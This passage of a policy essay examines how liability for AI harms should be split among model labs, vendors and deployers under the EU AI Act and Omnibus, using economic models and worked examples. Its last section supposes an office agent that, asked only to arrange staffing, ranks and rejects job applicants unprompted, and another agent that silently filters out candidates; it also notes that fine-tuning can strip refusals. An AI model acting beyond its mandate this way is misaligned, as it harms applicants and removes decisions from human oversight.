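In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, made the opposing case in a policy brief. It argued that general-purpose AI carried risks of its own and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. More than 50 experts and organisations supported the brief. In June, the European Parliament voted for duties on the providers of "foundation models", including managing risks, checking training data and documenting the model.

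In November 2023, when negotiations were nearly over, France, Germany and Italy pushed for the Act to regulate applications and leave foundation models to codes of conduct. Two promising young labs, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued against strict rules for models. The December compromise gave all model providers some duties and gave providers of the most capable models more, and the Act still has this structure.

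The labs' arguments favoured the outcome that would have cost them least. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, and Wang and colleagues have since made a better version of them. But the labs knew far more about their models' weaknesses than their customers did, and an Act without duties on model providers would have let the labs keep that knowledge to themselves.

### Parliament's second attempt

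Parliament returned to the issue during the Digital Omnibus negotiations. On 12 March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to general-purpose model providers and to make breaches punishable.

Under the committee's text, a lab whose model was part of a high-risk system would have had to cooperate closely with any company that took over as the system's provider. It would have had to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give reasonable access for testing. But the draft kept an exemption for cases in which the system's original provider had ruled out high-risk use. The exemption covered the whole paragraph, so a sentence in a chatbot company's terms could have released the lab from its duties as well.

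The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). In June, it replaced them with the text it had agreed with the Council, in a resolution with the same title (European Parliament, 2026).

The final law gave Parliament part of what it wanted. The list of documents, warnings and access survived, but it applies only to the original provider of the *system*. Labs instead come under Article 25(4), which now names suppliers of AI models but does not require their written agreements to cover known failure modes. That requirement was the most useful thing Parliament had asked for, because it would have burdened labs very little and their customers often can't find such faults themselves.

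### Answering for what you can change

Another approach divides the duties by control. The lab is responsible for the training, the recruitment-software company for its fine-tuning and prompts, and the retailer for its settings and staff. Reed and colleagues defend a version in which each company's responsibility depends on what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They would still keep the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, mainly responsible. Microsoft funded their research, and that default suits suppliers like Microsoft, though it also suits a regulator that already supervises the bank.

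The EU's Omnibus, for example, bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A design studio that uses an image generator for furniture adverts therefore does not break the ban, even if the provider neglected its safeguards.

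This works because lawmakers could describe the harm exactly and knew which precautions each party could take. The provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse and filter its output, and the deployer can avoid requesting the images.

Control is harder to divide when one company's work changes another's. Wang and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model can't be separated into the lab's component and the customer's. Nobody can remove the fine-tuner's contribution from the weights and inspect it, as a garage could with a faulty brake. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning helps, but it can't determine each company's share of a fault that needed both companies' work.

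Reed and colleagues cite another difficulty, which is that a company can fairly answer only for something it both knows about and controls. Often one company has the knowledge and another has the control. The lab may know that its model favours applicants with unbroken careers, while the retailer controls whether anybody reads the rejected applications. If each answers only for its own layer, the lab has no reason to warn the retailer, which has no reason to ask. Dividing the duties by control therefore works only if each company also has a duty to pass on what it knows.

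### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, offered a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to hold the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, which is the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then prevent the harm when doing so costs less than the harm itself. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in 1972. They argued that a court only has to decide who was best placed to judge whether prevention was worth the cost and to act on that judgement. The court doesn't have to compare the costs itself.

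Applied to AI, the test can give different answers for the same fault. Suppose a lab could remove its model's bias against employment gaps for €2 million, and each company that sells a hiring tool could correct its own product for €8,000. These figures are invented. With *n* such companies, the lab is the cheaper avoider if

€2,000,000 < *n* × €8,000

which means more than 250 companies. If only 50 companies sell hiring tools based on the model, they can fix the problem themselves for €400,000, a fifth of what the lab would spend. A fault that matters in every use is therefore usually the lab's to fix, and one that matters in a single trade is often cheaper to fix further down.

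The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) incident in July 2026 shows what can go wrong if a court looks only at the case in front of it. AISI could clearly have prevented that incident at the lowest cost, since changing a test set-up is much easier than retraining a model. But if AISI had borne the whole cost of the incident, Anthropic would have had less reason to fix a model that other customers might also connect to the internet. Retraining may be cheap when its cost is spread across thousands of customers, even if it looks expensive for a single incident.

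A deeper problem with Calabresi's test is that it assigns responsibility to one party even when several companies need to act together. A single company's precaution may leave much of the danger in place, as in the earlier example where the loss was lowest only if both companies took care. The chosen company could pay the others to do their part, but only if it knows who they are and can check their work. The test is therefore best for assigning one well-defined precaution, such as a warning or a confirmation step, and is much less useful for a whole product.

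### What happens when the companies bargain

These arguments mostly assume that each company decides independently how careful to be, but a lab and the company that adapts its model also negotiate over money, and each can adjust its effort to what it expects from the other. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled this in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023).

In one economic model, a "generalist" builds a technology and a "domain specialist" adapts it for one market. They first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then decides how much to invest, and after seeing the result, the specialist decides how much to improve it. The main finding is that for a wide range of costs and revenues, some splits lead both to contribute, even if one has much higher costs. With several specialists, each may contribute, free-ride on the generalist's work or stay out of the market.

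A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), extends their earlier work to include safety and a regulator. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies and enforces it strictly. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Suitable standards for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off.

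An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A lab and a recruitment-software company split their revenue equally. Buyers prefer safer tools, so a tool with a safety score of *s* brings in €*s* million. Adding *x* points to the score costs either company €*x*²/100 million.

Without any rule, each company receives half a million euros for every extra point. It keeps adding points until the next one costs that much:

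2*x*/100 = ½, so *x* = 25

The tool scores 50. If one company received all the revenue, each stage would add 50 points and the tool would score 100. Sharing the revenue halves the effort, for the same reason that sharing a loss weakens each company's incentive to prevent it.

Now suppose the law requires the recruitment-software company to sell only tools that score at least 40. Although the tool already scores more than that, the rule weakens the lab's incentive to contribute, because the lab now knows that its customer must reach 40 whatever happens. If the lab adds nothing, it spends nothing and still receives half of €40 million, or €20 million, which is more than the €18.75 million it earned before. The software company then has to add all 40 points itself.

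| Rule | Lab adds | Software company adds | Final score | Lab's profit, € million | Software company's profit, € million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Tool must score 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Lab must add 50, and tool must score 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Under the rule that binds both companies, each spends more but can count on the other to do the same. Both would sign such an agreement if they could trust each other to keep it, and the law makes that trust unnecessary.

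The example assumes a fixed revenue split. If the companies could renegotiate once they knew the rule, they could reduce the lab's share enough that it no longer gained from free-riding. A minimum of 40 would then do no harm, although one of 48 still could. A strong rule that applies only to the software company can also work. With a minimum of 60, the tool would score 60, but the lab would add only about 5 of those points and the software company would earn nothing.

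Whether this applies to real regulation depends on how much buyers will pay for safety. In the example, the tool scores 50 without a rule only because safer tools earn more. A retailer may not care how a tool treats parents, since the rejected applicants don't buy it. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would add any, and even a weak minimum would be an improvement. The warning that a weak minimum can backfire therefore applies better to security or reliability, which business customers already demand, than to discrimination.

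The example also treats safety as a score that each company adds to. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can remove the lab's safeguards, so a company that adapts a model may lower the score without knowing it. Strict enforcement assumes that a regulator can measure the score, which it can't do for a fault nobody has discovered. The example's result still undermines the common assumption that a light rule on users can do no harm, though it does not prove that regulating users is a mistake.

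### When the weights are public

After a lab publishes a model's weights, it cannot see who runs them, switch off a copy or force anyone to install a safer version. One repair no longer reaches every customer, which removes much of the case for putting the main duties on labs. If the lab in the leaking-data example published a corrected model, hundreds of copies of the old one could keep leaking data.

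The lab still controls everything up to publication. It can clean the data, test how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards, and decide whether to publish at all. Because it can't undo publication, there is a good argument for stricter testing before an open release than before a hosted one. A good argument against going too far is that a company with the weights can keep an old version for comparison, test it as often as it likes, and continue using it if the lab withdraws it, which helps investigators trace a failure.

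Regulating the user works reasonably well for open models when the user is an identifiable business. A retailer, for example, can be held responsible for a downloaded model as easily as for a hosted one. Regulation works badly against an anonymous person who removes a model's refusals and uses it for fraud, because the authorities would have to find that person first. For the most serious dangers, the decision to publish the model may therefore be the last point at which a regulator can act.

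If duties follow control, people who download a model take on more of them, so a provider might publish its weights partly to shed its own duties. The Omnibus deals with this sensibly in its ban on sexual images. A provider must have reasonable safeguards however it releases the model, though its release strategy, including open-source release, affects what corrections it must make when people get round them. A provider is not in breach if users can produce the images only after significant technical modification. How much fine-tuning counts as significant will matter a great deal, since a cheap fine-tune can make a model stop refusing.

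The result of Calabresi's test also depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, the lab can often prevent a fault once for everybody. Afterwards, the cheapest avoider may be a website that distributes the weights, since it can remove a dangerous version or attach a warning. It may also be a cloud company that runs the model for many customers. Neither trained the model nor chose its use, so people who consider only labs and deployers can easily overlook them.

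### When no company chose the high-risk use

Suppose the retailer gives a general office agent access to its email, calendar and personnel files, and a manager asks it to arrange staffing for Christmas. The agent finds 80 job applications in a shared inbox, ranks them, invites 12 people to interview and rejects the rest. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but the lab trained a general model, the agent's vendor sold an office assistant, and the manager only wanted enough staff for Christmas.

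Reed and colleagues distinguish between setting a goal, which the human user still does, and choosing how to reach it, which the user leaves to the agent. The AI Act's rule on changes of purpose, Article 25(1)(c), fits cases like that of a retailer that deliberately turns a chatbot into a hiring tool. When an agent arrives at a new use while choosing its method, it is hard to say that any company changed the purpose.

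The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 may close part of this gap. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a vendor that advertises its agent as able to "handle HR" could not rely on a clause in its terms that forbids using the agent for recruitment.

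That is a sound rule for misleading marketing, but it doesn't settle cases where the vendor is honest. If the vendor excludes recruitment in all its materials, but the agent ranks applicants anyway and they are rejected, the vendor has a good argument that the system is not high-risk. The retailer can reply that it never asked for a ranking.

In this case, duties on the lab could require it to train models to stop and ask before judging people. That would help in every product built on the model, though the lab can't know which inboxes an agent will open. Duties on the retailer make sense because it gave the agent access and is the applicants' prospective employer. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that businesses further down the chain need technical means to monitor or override an agent, and a duty to supervise achieves little without them.

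Dividing duties by control gives each company part of the job and also reveals a gap in the AI Act. Agents depend on tools, such as a connector that lets them read an applicant database. The makers of those tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act covers them mainly through contracts. A connector that blocked rejections until a human approved them might have prevented the episode.

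The cheapest precaution is probably for the vendor to build one confirmation step, for all its customers, that appears whenever the agent is about to accept, reject or rank people. This also avoids arguments about whose purpose it was, because the check depends on what the agent is about to do. It would fail if the agent didn't classify its action as a ranking, or if the manager clicked "approve" without reading, so the retailer would still need someone to review what the agent had done.

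A United Nations model law on automated contracting, which Reed and colleagues cite, offers a simpler approach for the person affected. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under a similar rule, the retailer would be responsible to the applicants, who could hardly have known that nobody had asked the agent to reject them. The retailer could then make a claim against the vendor if the confirmation step was missing.

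That rule is harder to apply when agents deal with each other. The retailer's agent might ask a recruitment agency's agent for candidates, and the second agent might drop everyone with an employment gap before sending the list. The retailer would find nothing wrong in its logs, and the agency might not know what the list was for. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising such interactions takes information no single company can collect. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the Act already requires companies to report. That would catch this case only if someone noticed that candidates were missing and reported it.
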